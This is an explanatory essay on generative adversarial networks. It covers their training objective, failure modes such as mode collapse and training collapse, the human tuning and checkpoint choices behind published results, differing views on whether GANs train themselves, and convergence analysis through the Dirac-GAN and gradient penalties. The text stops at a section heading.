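# Do adversarial generative networks train themselves? Human tuning, instability and oversight

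## How two networks train each other, and what people decide

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method for producing new data that resembles an existing collection, such as photographs of faces. It uses two neural networks, a generator that turns random noise into samples such as images, and a discriminator that scores how real each generated or real sample looks. Training adjusts the discriminator to better separate real samples from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to produce samples that score higher. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and likened the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police, whose competition improves both until nobody can tell the counterfeit notes from genuine ones.

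A GAN trains itself in the sense that nobody has to write down what makes a face look real. The discriminator supplies that standard, which gets stricter as the fakes improve. But "trains itself" can mean several things, from learning without labels to improving without limit, and a GAN may do one of them and not another. Judging which ones apply requires knowing what the training procedure does and what it leaves to people.

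### The objective

Goodfellow and colleagues write the contest as a two-player game over a single quantity, V:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}(x)}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z(z)}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

$x$ is a data item, such as an image, and $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that real items come from, which the training set approximates in practice. The noise $z$ is a list of random numbers drawn from $p_z$, a distribution that the designer picks, usually normal or uniform. $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from $z$. $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that $x$ is real. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over draws from the distribution written beneath it, and log is the natural logarithm. Training adjusts the discriminator's parameters to make $V$ large ($\max_D$) and the generator's parameters to make it small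 ($\min_G$).

Suppose the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.1. Both logarithms are then log 0.9, about −0.105, so V is about −0.21, close to its upper limit of 0. If the generator improves until the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, V falls to 2 log 0.5, about −1.39. The generator affects only the second term, since the first doesn't contain G.

### The loop

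The training algorithm alternates between the two networks:

1. Draw a small batch of real examples from the training set.
2. Draw an equal number of noise vectors and run them through the generator.
3. Update the discriminator: compute how V for this batch changes with each of the discriminator's parameters (the gradient), and move the parameters a small step in the direction that raises V.
4. Draw fresh noise and generate a new batch.
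5. Update the generator: compute the gradient of the second term with respect to the generator's parameters, and move them a small step in the direction that lowers it.
6. Go back to step 1, until the loop has run a preset number of times.

Steps 1 to 3 may repeat k times before the generator is updated. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would take too much computation and, on a finite data set, would also cause overfitting.

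In step 5 the discriminator trains the generator. The gradient passes backwards from the score through the discriminator's layers to the pixels of the generated image, and from there into the generator. It gives the direction each pixel would have to change to make the image score as more real. The generator never receives a real image, so it learns about the data only through this gradient.

Early in training, the fakes are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. In that region $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat, so the generator gets only a weak training signal. Goodfellow and colleagues propose having the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. The discriminator usually ends in a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In that case, the slope with respect to the sigmoid's input has size D for the first expression and 1 − D for the second.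 For a fake that scores 0.01, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99. The fix works, and it is a small example of a person seeing that a procedure has stalled and rewriting it.

### Two ways to fail

The two networks have to stay in step during training. If the discriminator stays fixed, the generator lowers V most by turning every noise vector into whichever single image scores highest, because the discriminator scores images one at a time and nothing in V directly rewards variety. That image keeps its advantage until the discriminator is updated to score it lower. Goodfellow and colleagues warned against training the generator too long without updating the discriminator and called the result "the Helvetica scenario". It is now usually called mode collapse, which means that the generator produces only a small part of the variety in the data. For example, a GAN for handwritten digits might draw convincing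 sevens and nothing else.

Training collapse is a different failure, a sudden and lasting loss of sample quality during a run. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, describe it in BigGAN, a family of large image generators that they trained mainly on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Quality fell from its peak to its lowest value within a few hundred iterations. In one typical run, this happened after about 200,000 iterations of apparently healthy training. When they froze the generator shortly before a collapse, the discriminator stayed stable. When they froze the discriminator instead, the generator collapsed at once, and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. Once a discriminator stops learning, it almost immediately stops providing a usable training signal, however good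 it was before.

### A number for image quality

The losses do not measure how good the images are, because each network's loss depends on the current state of the other. Researchers therefore use separate measures. A popular one is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which comes from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*. They pass the training images through Inception-v3, an existing image classifier, and record the activity of a late layer, where the numbers correspond to visual features rather than to single pixels. They do the same with 50,000 generated images. Then they summarise each set by its mean and its covariance, which describes how the features spread and vary together, and compute

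$$\text{FID} = \|m-m_w\|_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance for the generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ those for the real ones, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better.

For a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. The first term grows when the generated images differ from the real ones on average. The second grows when they vary too much or too little, so a mode-collapsed generator scores worse even if every image it makes is flawless. Heusel and colleagues show generated faces with FIDs from 500 down to 3, and BigGAN lowered the best score on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels from 18.65 to 7.4. The measure misses some faults. Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are GANs Created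 Equal?* that a program that simply stored the training images would get a perfect score.

### What people decide

People choose the data, the architecture of both networks and the loss before training starts. Goodfellow and colleagues used handwritten digits, a database of faces and a set of small colour photographs. When Brock and colleagues moved from ImageNet to a collection of 300 million images, they kept only those with the 8,500 most common labels. They also cropped and rescaled their training pictures.

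People also choose the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed outside the learning process, such as the learning rate (the size of each update step), the batch size, the number k and the strength of any penalty term. Lucic and colleagues note that the same algorithm can get very different scores when the architecture, hyperparameters, data set or even random seed changes, and that the ranking of algorithms can depend on how much computation goes into searching for settings. The search methods have often been simple. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, report a mix of cross-validation, random search over a grid and choice by hand. Heusel and colleagues prove that a scheme with separate learning rates for the two networks converges under stated assumptions, but they still had to find workable rates for each experiment. With the same type of GAN, the generator's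 rate ended up 50 times the discriminator's on a set of celebrity faces and 5 times on the small colour photographs.

Brock and colleagues monitored weights, gradients and losses during training for signs of coming collapse. The most informative were the largest singular values of the weight matrices (roughly, how strongly a layer can stretch its input), but these grew throughout training and no fixed threshold marked the onset of collapse. So they tried intervening by resuming training with changed settings from checkpoints (saved copies of the networks) made ten or twenty thousand iterations before a collapse. Raising either network's learning rate caused immediate collapse. Lowering the generator's rate delayed collapse, in some cases by over a hundred thousand iterations, but performance then stalled or slowly declined. In the end they accepted collapse late in training and used early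 stopping.

When training is stopped early, someone has to choose which checkpoint counts as the result. In their experiments with larger batches, Brock and colleagues report scores from checkpoints saved just before collapse, while Heusel and colleagues set the stopping point at the update where the best models' FID no longer fell. The published scores therefore describe networks at a point that people selected, and longer training could have produced much worse ones. BigGAN's users also choose how closely to restrict the input noise to values near zero when they generate images. A tighter restriction makes individual images better but the whole set less varied, so the choice depends on what the images are for. Finally, the BigGAN team decided to publish code and trained generators, which the training procedure neither required nor prevented.

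These are research runs, near the limit of what worked at the time. Someone who reuses a published recipe on similar data makes far fewer choices, but only because others have already made them.

### Automation, and four senses of autonomy

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation authority's human-factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. This definition is weak for a GAN because "function" can mean either carrying out a fixed procedure or choosing or revising the procedure. It is useful to call the first automation and the second autonomy.

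*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work more finely, into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The model was not designed for neural network training, but it fits the BigGAN runs reasonably well. Software drew the batches, logged the statistics and executed every update. Software and researchers shared the analysis, with a program computing the singular values and researchers interpreting them. Researchers also selected any action outside the fixed update rule, such as changing a rate, restarting or stopping. A single rating of how autonomous such training is would average over functions at opposite ends of the scale. Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes human work as well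 as replacing it. In a GAN, people no longer specify what a realistic image is and instead spend their time keeping two networks in balance.

The claim that a GAN trains itself can mean any of four things. The mildest is label-free learning, in which no person labels the training examples. The 2014 loop is label-free in this sense. Its discriminator does learn from a label, real or generated, but the program assigns it automatically according to which batch each image came from. Lucic and colleagues describe unconditional GANs, which produce images like the ones in the collection, as learning from unlabelled data only. A class-conditional GAN, which produces an image of a requested category, is not label-free. Mirza and Osindero built one by feeding extra information $y$, such as the category, to both networks, so that $D(x)$ becomes $D(x|y)$ and $G(z)$ becomes $G(z|y)$ in the objective.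 For their digits, $y$ was the digit's class. For their photographs, the networks learned to produce descriptive tags from pictures that users of the photo site Flickr had tagged for their own purposes, which is still human labelling. BigGAN is class-conditional too, so some of the most impressive images of its period came from a system that was not label-free.

The plain training loop can run unattended from start to finish because none of its steps requires a person. Most BigGAN models trained for 24 to 48 hours, and a computer can execute updates for that long without supervision. But the algorithm as printed doesn't check image quality. It runs for a number of iterations that somebody set, even if training collapses halfway, so completing a run is no evidence that training went well.

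A self-tuning system would choose its settings and repair failed runs without a person. The 2014 loop does neither. The researcher sets k, the batch size and the learning rate at the start, and no step revises them based on results. A second program wrapped around the loop might choose the settings and repair failed runs, but whether such programs work well enough to replace the researcher is an empirical question.

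In the strongest sense, a GAN that trains itself would keep improving in quality with no new human data or judgement. The training objective gives some reason to doubt this. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, under idealised conditions, the generator's distribution converges to the distribution of the data. The discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere and provides no further signal for improvement. So the best case for the plain loop is to match the data that people supplied. This result does not settle whether other set-ups could keep improving, such as a GAN that trains partly on its own output or takes its standard of quality from somewhere else.

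## The main views on autonomy and on oversight

Some of the disagreement about whether GANs train themselves is only about wording. A journalist who says that a GAN teaches itself, meaning that it learns without labels, and an engineer who says that GANs hardly ever train properly, meaning that it is hard to find settings that work, can both be right. The rest of the disagreement is real, and it affects what kind of oversight makes sense. Oversight here means an accountable person's ability to see what a system is doing and to stop or change it.

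### The contest needs no human teacher

In 2017 Will Knight profiled Goodfellow for MIT Technology Review and credited him with enabling a machine to "effectively teach itself" about the world. Knight's next sentence shows that he meant only that such a system could learn without painstakingly labelled training data.

A year later, MIT Technology Review went further. *The GANfather* (2018) predicted that GANs would make machines "less reliant on humans to instruct them about the world". The reason given is again the need for labels, since programmers often have to tell a system which of a million pictures contain a pedestrian. But the article also describes a hypothetical self-driving car that teaches itself about many road conditions without leaving the garage, and suggests that historians may see GANs as a big step towards machines with a human-like consciousness. Such a car would improve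 by driving on roads it had made up, without new data from outside, which comes close to open-ended improvement. The article also describes the limits of existing GANs. One trained on dogs can draw a dog with a new pattern of spots but not a new animal, and one trained on cat pictures added random letters to its cats because the collection included captioned memes.

VentureBeat's *How generative artificial networks are accelerating AI learning* (2017) described two algorithms "designed to continuously one-up each other", with the generator and the judge both improving over time. Read literally, this is also open-ended improvement, since no end point is given. In the 2018 article, the contest ends when the discriminator can no longer tell real from fake.

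Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, made a better case than the press did. KDnuggets' *Yann LeCun Quora Session Overview* (2016) reproduces part of it, including his opinion that adversarial training was the most interesting idea in machine learning in ten years. He argued that the discriminator has to develop a good internal representation of the data to tell real data from everything else, and that an engineer can then reuse that representation in a classifier. With a million unlabelled photographs and a thousand labelled ones, for example, the GAN could learn visual features from the million, and the thousand would be needed only to attach names to those features. The generator learns to map each noise vector to a point on the surface that real images occupy. In LeCun's example, taking the noise vector for a man with glasses, subtracting the one for a man without glasses and adding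 the one for a woman without glasses produces a woman with glasses, even though nobody told the network what glasses are.

The teacher in this scheme can be a machine partly because it keeps learning, so a trick that fools it now may not fool it after the next update. Goodfellow described a case without that safeguard in an interview for the *GAN Special Issue!* (2020) of The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI. He had once thought of using a neural network to score a speech-synthesis contest, but dropped the idea because contestants could have cheated by overfitting to that network. He also recalled that his first GAN took about an hour of work. It drew recognisable digits after tens of minutes of training, but its pictures "looked like crap" when it was trained on a more varied collection.

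LeCun hoped for unsupervised learning, which is a narrower goal than a machine that runs without people. In *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments*, Piekniewski (2016) reports that LeCun described unsupervised learning and predictive models as the obstacle researchers now face, perhaps with others behind it. Piekniewski agreed about the obstacle but doubted that adversarial training would do much to help LeCun overcome it. In a Communications of the ACM interview about Facebook's AI laboratory, the interviewee lists learning from unlabelled video and autonomous systems whose behaviour no person directly controls as separate interests. Goodfellow claimed a reduced need for labels, but said on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ian Goodfellow* episode that unsupervised methods still need a lot of unlabelled data.

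### It works only with expert tuning

Researchers who trained large GANs in the same years gave a different account. Brock and colleagues wrote that, without added stabilisation techniques, the procedure is "notoriously brittle" and needs finely tuned settings to work at all. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) wrote in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* that training required a lot of hyperparameter tuning, work on the architecture and a non-trivial number of "tricks". One sentence earlier, they described GANs as learning in an unsupervised fashion. The two descriptions are consistent, because a system can learn without labels and still need constant attention.

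Part of the case that training is brittle is Brock and colleagues' conclusion that stability comes from the interaction between the generator and the discriminator, not from either alone. An engineer therefore can't stabilise each network separately and expect the pair to work. Settings that were stable in small models also failed in BigGAN, and Kurach and colleagues observed that commonly used settings work on some data sets and may fail completely on others. There are far too many combinations of loss, penalty, normalisation and architecture to test them all, so somebody has to decide which ones are worth trying.

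Lucic and colleagues found that most GAN algorithms reach similar scores given enough search over settings and enough restarts. They suggested that reported improvements may come more from tuning and computation than from new algorithms. If so, some of what looks like the machine's own improvement comes from people searching harder for good settings.

This view also appears in less formal sources. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, told MIT Technology Review that GANs are temperamental, and the article attributes generated animals with two heads to the difficulty of calibrating the two networks. The Batch mentions that researchers routinely weaken the discriminator so that the generator can compete, which would seem unnecessary if the contest ran itself.

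Researchers have continued to report unstable training since the GANs of 2018. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) call GAN training highly unstable and especially sensitive to the learning rate. When they enlarged their networks without changing the settings, training often diverged, whereas diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many steps, can keep the same settings at every size. They attribute the problem to wider layers, whose output changes more at each update even at the same learning rate. They therefore lower the rate in proportion to the width, so a network twice as wide gets half the rate. This removes the need to search for a new rate at each size, though someone still tunes the base model.

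All of these researchers deny that a GAN tunes itself, and most would not trust the result of a large run left unattended. But a person does not have to do all the tuning. Kurach and colleagues let a program choose many of their settings based on the scores of earlier trials.

### Better losses and architectures cure the instability

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, try to refute the claim that GANs are difficult to train. They say the field had been treating the symptoms of training problems rather than their causes. For example, StyleGAN, a widely used family of image generators, uses a penalised loss that makes training more stable but reduces variety, and then a separate trick to restore some of that variety. They argue that a loss that handles both instability and lost variety makes such tricks unnecessary and lets engineers replace the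 dated architecture too. They call the resulting model R3GAN.

Huang and colleagues use a relativistic loss, taken from earlier work, in which the discriminator compares each fake with a real image. In the ordinary game, the discriminator scores each image alone, against a single boundary between real and fake. Suppose that real photographs score around 5 and the boundary is at 0. A fake that scores 1 already passes, so training does little to improve it further, and the generator can push all its fakes just past the boundary in the same place, a failure called mode collapse. Under the relativistic loss, the same fake is about 4 points behind the real image. Because every real image serves as a point of comparison, the generator can no longer do well by ignoring part of the data.

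The paired loss doesn't always converge by itself, so they add two gradient penalties:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right] \qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_G}\left[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\right]$$

$\nabla_x D(x)$ measures how steeply the discriminator's score changes as the pixels of $x$ change, $p_G$ is the distribution of generated images, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. $R_1$ applies the penalty to real images and $R_2$ to generated ones. If the generator matches the data at the end of training but the discriminator's score still slopes in some direction, that slope pushes the generator away from the solution, the discriminator reacts, and the two keep oscillating. The penalties flatten the slope, so the generator can continue to match the data.

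Huang and colleagues prove that training with either penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution and takes small enough steps. They admit that a real run is highly unlikely to start there, and they use both penalties because $R_1$ alone failed in their test. They also tuned the hyperparameters and training schedule of their final model. So they claim more reliable runs with fewer things to get right, which is well short of self-tuning.

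Others have adopted this view, sometimes in stronger terms. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), which applies R3GAN to embryo images, says the model removes the need for normalisation and weight-initialisation tricks. R3GAN has no normalisation layers, but it does use a special initialisation, which Huang and colleagues chose to make up for their absence.

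Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, reason the same way about a relative of the GAN. They use an adversarial loss to turn a slow diffusion model into a generator that needs only one step, a kind of training that had been unstable for modern text-to-image models. They ask whether adversarial training itself fails at this scale or whether the problem lies in the critic, their term for the discriminator. In their early runs, quality rose quickly, then oscillated and slowly declined. They suspected a random mixing of image features, which earlier designs drew once at the start and then kept. When they replaced only the mixing in saved critics with a fresh draw, the gap between the scores of real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. The critics had learned to tell the two apart only through the mixing they were trained with. Redrawing the mixing at regular intervals during training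 removed the late decline. This is strong evidence for the view because it traces an instability that seemed inherent to a single design choice that engineers can change.

### The danger lies in what people do with the output

Concerns about GANs are mostly about the people who use them. Huang and colleagues warn that generative models can cause direct harm through personalised deepfakes and harm society through disinformation, such as fake influencers. In 2020, The Batch raised similar concerns about jilted lovers who paste an ex's face onto another body and politicians who appear to speak a minority's language.

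On this view, oversight should concentrate on the people who publish or run a generator and those who spread its output. A trained generator does nothing until somebody runs it, and the same method can produce medical images for research or a forged video. Monitoring the training more closely would not reveal which of these a later user intends to make.

Some of the same people think detection alone won't be enough. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, was looking for cues such as the slight changes of colour that breathing causes in a face, but he told MIT Technology Review that GANs would adapt and that defenders were "in a weak position". A forger who has a detector can train a generator against it, just as a GAN trains its generator against its discriminator. The Batch reports that researchers did this to their own detector of generated images, and its accuracy fell below 65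 percent. Goodfellow didn't expect a purely technological solution either. He suggested teaching children to critique misleading claims, for instance in debating classes.

### A self-improving system needs supervision while it trains

The other position on oversight starts from the system rather than its users. If a system improves by its own standard, and no person decides what "better" means, nobody can be sure in advance what it will be able to do when the run ends. A check at the end may come too late to prevent an unwanted result. Someone accountable therefore has to see intermediate results and be able to halt the run, and setting the number of iterations in advance is not enough.

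Some facts about GANs fit this argument. Nobody writes down the discriminator's standard, and it keeps shifting. Training can also introduce a fault without a malicious user. According to The Batch, GANs tend to favour common examples and ignore rare ones, so a face generator may underrepresent minorities.

Still, GAN researchers have mostly not argued this way. Farid, Goodfellow, and Huang and colleagues were all talking about misuse. Brock and colleagues monitored their training runs closely, but they were looking for collapse. Goodfellow came closest when he warned that earlier technologists had treated security as an afterthought, but he was talking about attackers there too. The argument concerns self-improving systems in general, and it applies fully to GANs only if they improve in the open-ended way that VentureBeat's description implied.

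### Where the views part

The most basic dispute is whether training converges. Huang and colleagues guarantee convergence near the solution, but real runs start far from it. If training usually reaches the solution anyway, it is reasonable to rely on unattended runs, but if it tends to cycle or collapse, a person or an automated system has to monitor it.

The main questions about tuning are how many settings someone has to try when a recipe is moved to new data or larger networks, and whether a program can try them instead. Results from Hyun and colleagues complicate both views. They trained with an approximation of R3GAN's loss, and enlarging the networks still often broke training, but they could then follow one simple rule instead of searching for new settings.

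Judging the results is separate from tuning. The discriminator scores images during training, but it does not determine which checkpoint to keep or whether the images suit their purpose. LeCun's argument leaves open how those decisions are made, but the idea that two networks improve each other forever cannot, because it assumes that a stricter discriminator always means better images.

The limit set by human data matters most for the larger claims in the press. To keep improving after matching its training data, a GAN would need another standard, obtained without human input.

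A thought experiment can separate harms by their source. Even if training were perfectly supervised and the generator came out exactly as its makers intended, supervision would not have prevented the harm if a stranger could still use the generator to put somebody's face in a pornographic video. If nobody ever misused the generator, any remaining harm would have to come from the training, the data or the way its makers chose to deploy it.

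## Does the contest lead to better output by itself?

A proof in the paper that introduced GANs shows that two competing networks will improve each other until the output is perfect, but it assumes an idealised procedure that no real training run carries out. In practice, the contest can stall, cycle or produce good images without reaching the kind of solution the proof describes.

### The 2014 theorem

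Goodfellow and colleagues first hold the generator fixed and work out the best discriminator against it. Let $p_g$ be the distribution of generated images. An image $x$ contributes $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$ to the objective V, and this contribution is largest when

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

The discriminator's best score for an image is 0.75 if the image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, and 0.5 if it is equally common in both.

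Putting this discriminator back into V gives the loss of a generator that faces the best possible opponent:

$$\max_D V(D,G)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)$$

JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. With $m$ as the average of the two distributions, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{m(x)}\right]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\!\left[\log\frac{p_g(x)}{m(x)}\right]$$

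The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, about 0.69, for distributions that don't overlap. So the generator's loss runs from 0, when there is no overlap, down to −log 4, about −1.39, when the generated images match the data. Against a perfect discriminator, any reduction in the loss means the generated distribution has moved closer to the real one.

The last step is to show that training reaches the minimum. For any fixed discriminator, V is an average over $p_g$, so it changes linearly with $p_g$. The maximum of many linear functions is convex, or bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. Sufficiently small steps downhill therefore end at $p_g=p_{\text{data}}$.

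This argument assumes that both networks can represent any function the proof requires, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that each update changes $p_g$ directly. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states the last condition more generally: the game converges if training can update both players directly "in function space", that is, adjusting the output for each input separately.

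Real training doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. It changes a network's weights, and a single weight affects the images made from many noise vectors. Averaging the weights of two generators doesn't produce a mixture of their images, so a loss that is bowl-shaped in $p_g$ can have many dips and ridges when plotted against the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that a neural network introduces multiple critical points, and they relied on such networks performing well in practice rather than on a guarantee. Their networks, like all networks, also had limited capacity, and their discriminator took only one step per round, so it tracked its optimum at best approximately.

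### When the discriminator gets too good

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) showed in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that training the discriminator for longer in each round makes the generator's updates worse. An engineer therefore can't easily repair the condition about the discriminator by using more computing power.

Their explanation starts with the number of dimensions. Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels, which takes 49,152 numbers to describe. However complicated the network, its images can fill at most a 100-dimensional surface within the 49,152-dimensional space of possible images. Real photographs probably occupy a thin surface too, because almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like noise. Two thin surfaces hardly ever coincide over any appreciable area, just as two sheets of paper held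 at random angles in a room meet along a line at most.

A discriminator can therefore separate real images from generated ones perfectly, with a score of 1 all around the surface of real images and 0 all around the surface of generated ones. The generator learns only from the slope of that score, and the score is flat around every image, so the generator has nothing to learn from. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same defect. If every real example is the number 0 and every fake is 0.001, the divergence is log 2, the same as if every fake were 1,000. It drops to 0 only when the fakes are exactly 0, so the loss doesn't indicate that 0.001 is nearly right.

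Real discriminators only approximate the perfect one. If $\varepsilon$ bounds how far a discriminator is from perfect, in both its scores and its slopes, Arjovsky and Bottou prove that

$$\|\text{generator's gradient}\|<M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly the generator's output responds to changes in its weights. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the bound about a hundredfold.

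They tested this on DCGAN, an early design for image generators. After training it for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, they froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator from the 25th pass, whose samples were already very good. Over 4,000 iterations, the generator's gradient shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude. Because a weak discriminator gives the generator inaccurate directions and a strong one gives almost none, the engineer has to decide how much to train the discriminator.

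Goodfellow and colleagues' alternative loss, in which the generator maximises $\log D(G(z))$, keeps the gradient from vanishing in this way. Arjovsky and Bottou found that it has problems of its own. When the two distributions overlap and the discriminator is optimal, the alternative update is a step towards lowering

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})-2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_g\,\|\,p_{\text{data}})$$

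The Jensen-Shannon term now has the wrong sign, so this part of the update pushes the two distributions apart. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p_g/p_{\text{data}})$ over generated images. It becomes very large if the generator makes images that never occur in the data, but increases only slightly if the generator leaves out whole groups of real ones. This fits the results researchers saw in practice, where images were convincing but had too little variety.

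When the distributions barely overlap, the alternative loss also makes updates erratic. Computing the gradient of $\log D$ involves dividing by D, which is close to 0 for a fake that the discriminator rejects, so small errors in the discriminator become large errors in the update. If the discriminator's errors are independent random noise, each component of the update follows a Cauchy distribution, which has infinite variance, and averaging over a larger batch doesn't make it steadier. Arjovsky and Bottou acknowledge that the independence assumption is too strong. But in the same DCGAN experiment, gradients under this loss grew rapidly as the discriminator improved, and the resulting updates made the samples noticeably worse.

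They propose adding random noise to the images the discriminator sees. The noise thickens both surfaces until they overlap, so the score has a useful slope again. The engineer gradually reduces the noise during training, which means choosing another schedule.

### The Dirac-GAN

Even with a useful gradient, the two networks can chase each other without ever settling. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, demonstrated this with the Dirac-GAN, an example small enough to solve by hand. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator ignores its noise and always outputs one number, $\theta$. The discriminator's score is $D(x)=\psi x$, a straight line through 0 with slope $\psi$. Each network thus has a single parameter. In the notation of Mescheder and colleagues, a high score marks a sample as fake, the reverse of the convention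 used so far. The objective is

$$L(\theta,\psi)=f(\psi\theta)+f(0),\qquad f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$$

which the generator minimises and the discriminator maximises. This $f$ gives the loss of the original GAN. The only equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, where the fake matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

With infinitely small steps, training follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\psi f'(\psi\theta),\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=\theta f'(\psi\theta)$$

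Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $\psi$ and adding the results gives zero, so $\theta^2+\psi^2$ is constant. The parameters therefore circle the solution without ever getting closer to it.

Suppose training starts with $\theta=1$ and a flat discriminator, $\psi=0$. The fake is to the right of the real data, so the discriminator tilts to give higher scores on the right, and the tilt pushes the fake to the left. When $\theta$ reaches 0, the output is perfect. But at that moment $\psi$ is 1, the steepest slope of the cycle, so the fake moves past the target. The discriminator then tilts the other way, and the same thing happens from the other side. The output gets better by itself for a quarter of the cycle, then worse for the next quarter.

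Actual training takes finite steps. If both networks update simultaneously with learning rate $h$, each step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$. For this loss, $f'(0)=1/2$, so with $h=0.1$ the factor is about 1.00125, and the distance grows about 3.5-fold over 1,000 steps. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the networks take turns instead, as in the 2014 loop, the parameters neither spiral out nor close in for any reasonable learning rate. Mescheder and colleagues observed stable cycles.

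They also tried giving the networks different learning rates, a scheme that Heusel and colleagues had proved convergent under stated assumptions, but this didn't help. The proof assumes that the best discriminator changes continuously with the generator. In the Dirac-GAN, there is no best discriminator unless $\theta$ is exactly 0, because at any other value a steeper slope always raises the objective.

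Photographs are far more complex than a single number, but the cause of the circling applies to them too. Even when the generated images lie on the thin surface of real ones, the discriminator is not penalized for keeping a slope that pushes them off it. Mescheder and colleagues note that earlier proofs of local convergence avoided this problem by assuming that the data fill the space around them, which may well be untrue of natural images.

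### What a penalty changes

A gradient penalty gives the discriminator a reason to flatten out. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is $\psi$ everywhere, so the penalties on real and on generated data, R1 and R2, both reduce to $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$. This adds $-\gamma\psi$ to the discriminator's update. Near the equilibrium, the rates of change of $\theta$ and $\psi$ are then approximately the matrix

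$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\ f'(0)&-\gamma\end{pmatrix}$$

multiplied by the current values of $\theta$ and $\psi$. The eigenvalues of this matrix determine what happens. A negative real part means that the distance shrinks, a positive one that it grows, and an imaginary part means rotation. They solve

$$\det(\lambda I-J)=\lambda(\lambda+\gamma)+f'(0)^2=0$$

which gives

$$\lambda=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}$$

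Without a penalty, the eigenvalues are $\pm f'(0)i$, so the motion is pure rotation. Any positive $\gamma$ makes both real parts negative. With $\gamma=0.2$, the eigenvalues are about $-0.1\pm0.49i$, so training spirals inwards. At the same learning rate of 0.1, with simultaneous updates, 1,000 steps shrink the distance to the equilibrium to about 0.00015 of its starting value.

Huang and colleagues derive the same matrix for the paired loss of R3GAN, but the eigenvalue formula in their appendix has $f'(0)$ where the determinant of the matrix gives $f'(0)^2$. Their conclusion still holds, because the eigenvalues have negative real parts in both versions.

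The misprint does affect the formula for the penalty strength needed to remove the rotation. The correct value is $\gamma=2f'(0)$, which is 1 here, while the misprinted formula would give about 1.41. At $\gamma=1$, training approaches the solution without circling, and almost none of the initial distance remains after 1,000 steps. A much stronger penalty slows training because it keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets hardly any signal. With $\gamma=10$ and a discriminator that starts flat, about 8 percent of the distance remains after 1,000 steps. So the penalty makes training converge, but the speed depends on $\gamma$, which the training loop doesn't choose.

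The penalty has to push the slope towards zero. WGAN-GP, a popular method that pushes the slope towards 1 instead, doesn't converge on the Dirac-GAN. Mescheder and colleagues point out that people had nevertheless used WGAN-GP successfully, and they left the explanation to future research.

### What local convergence leaves out

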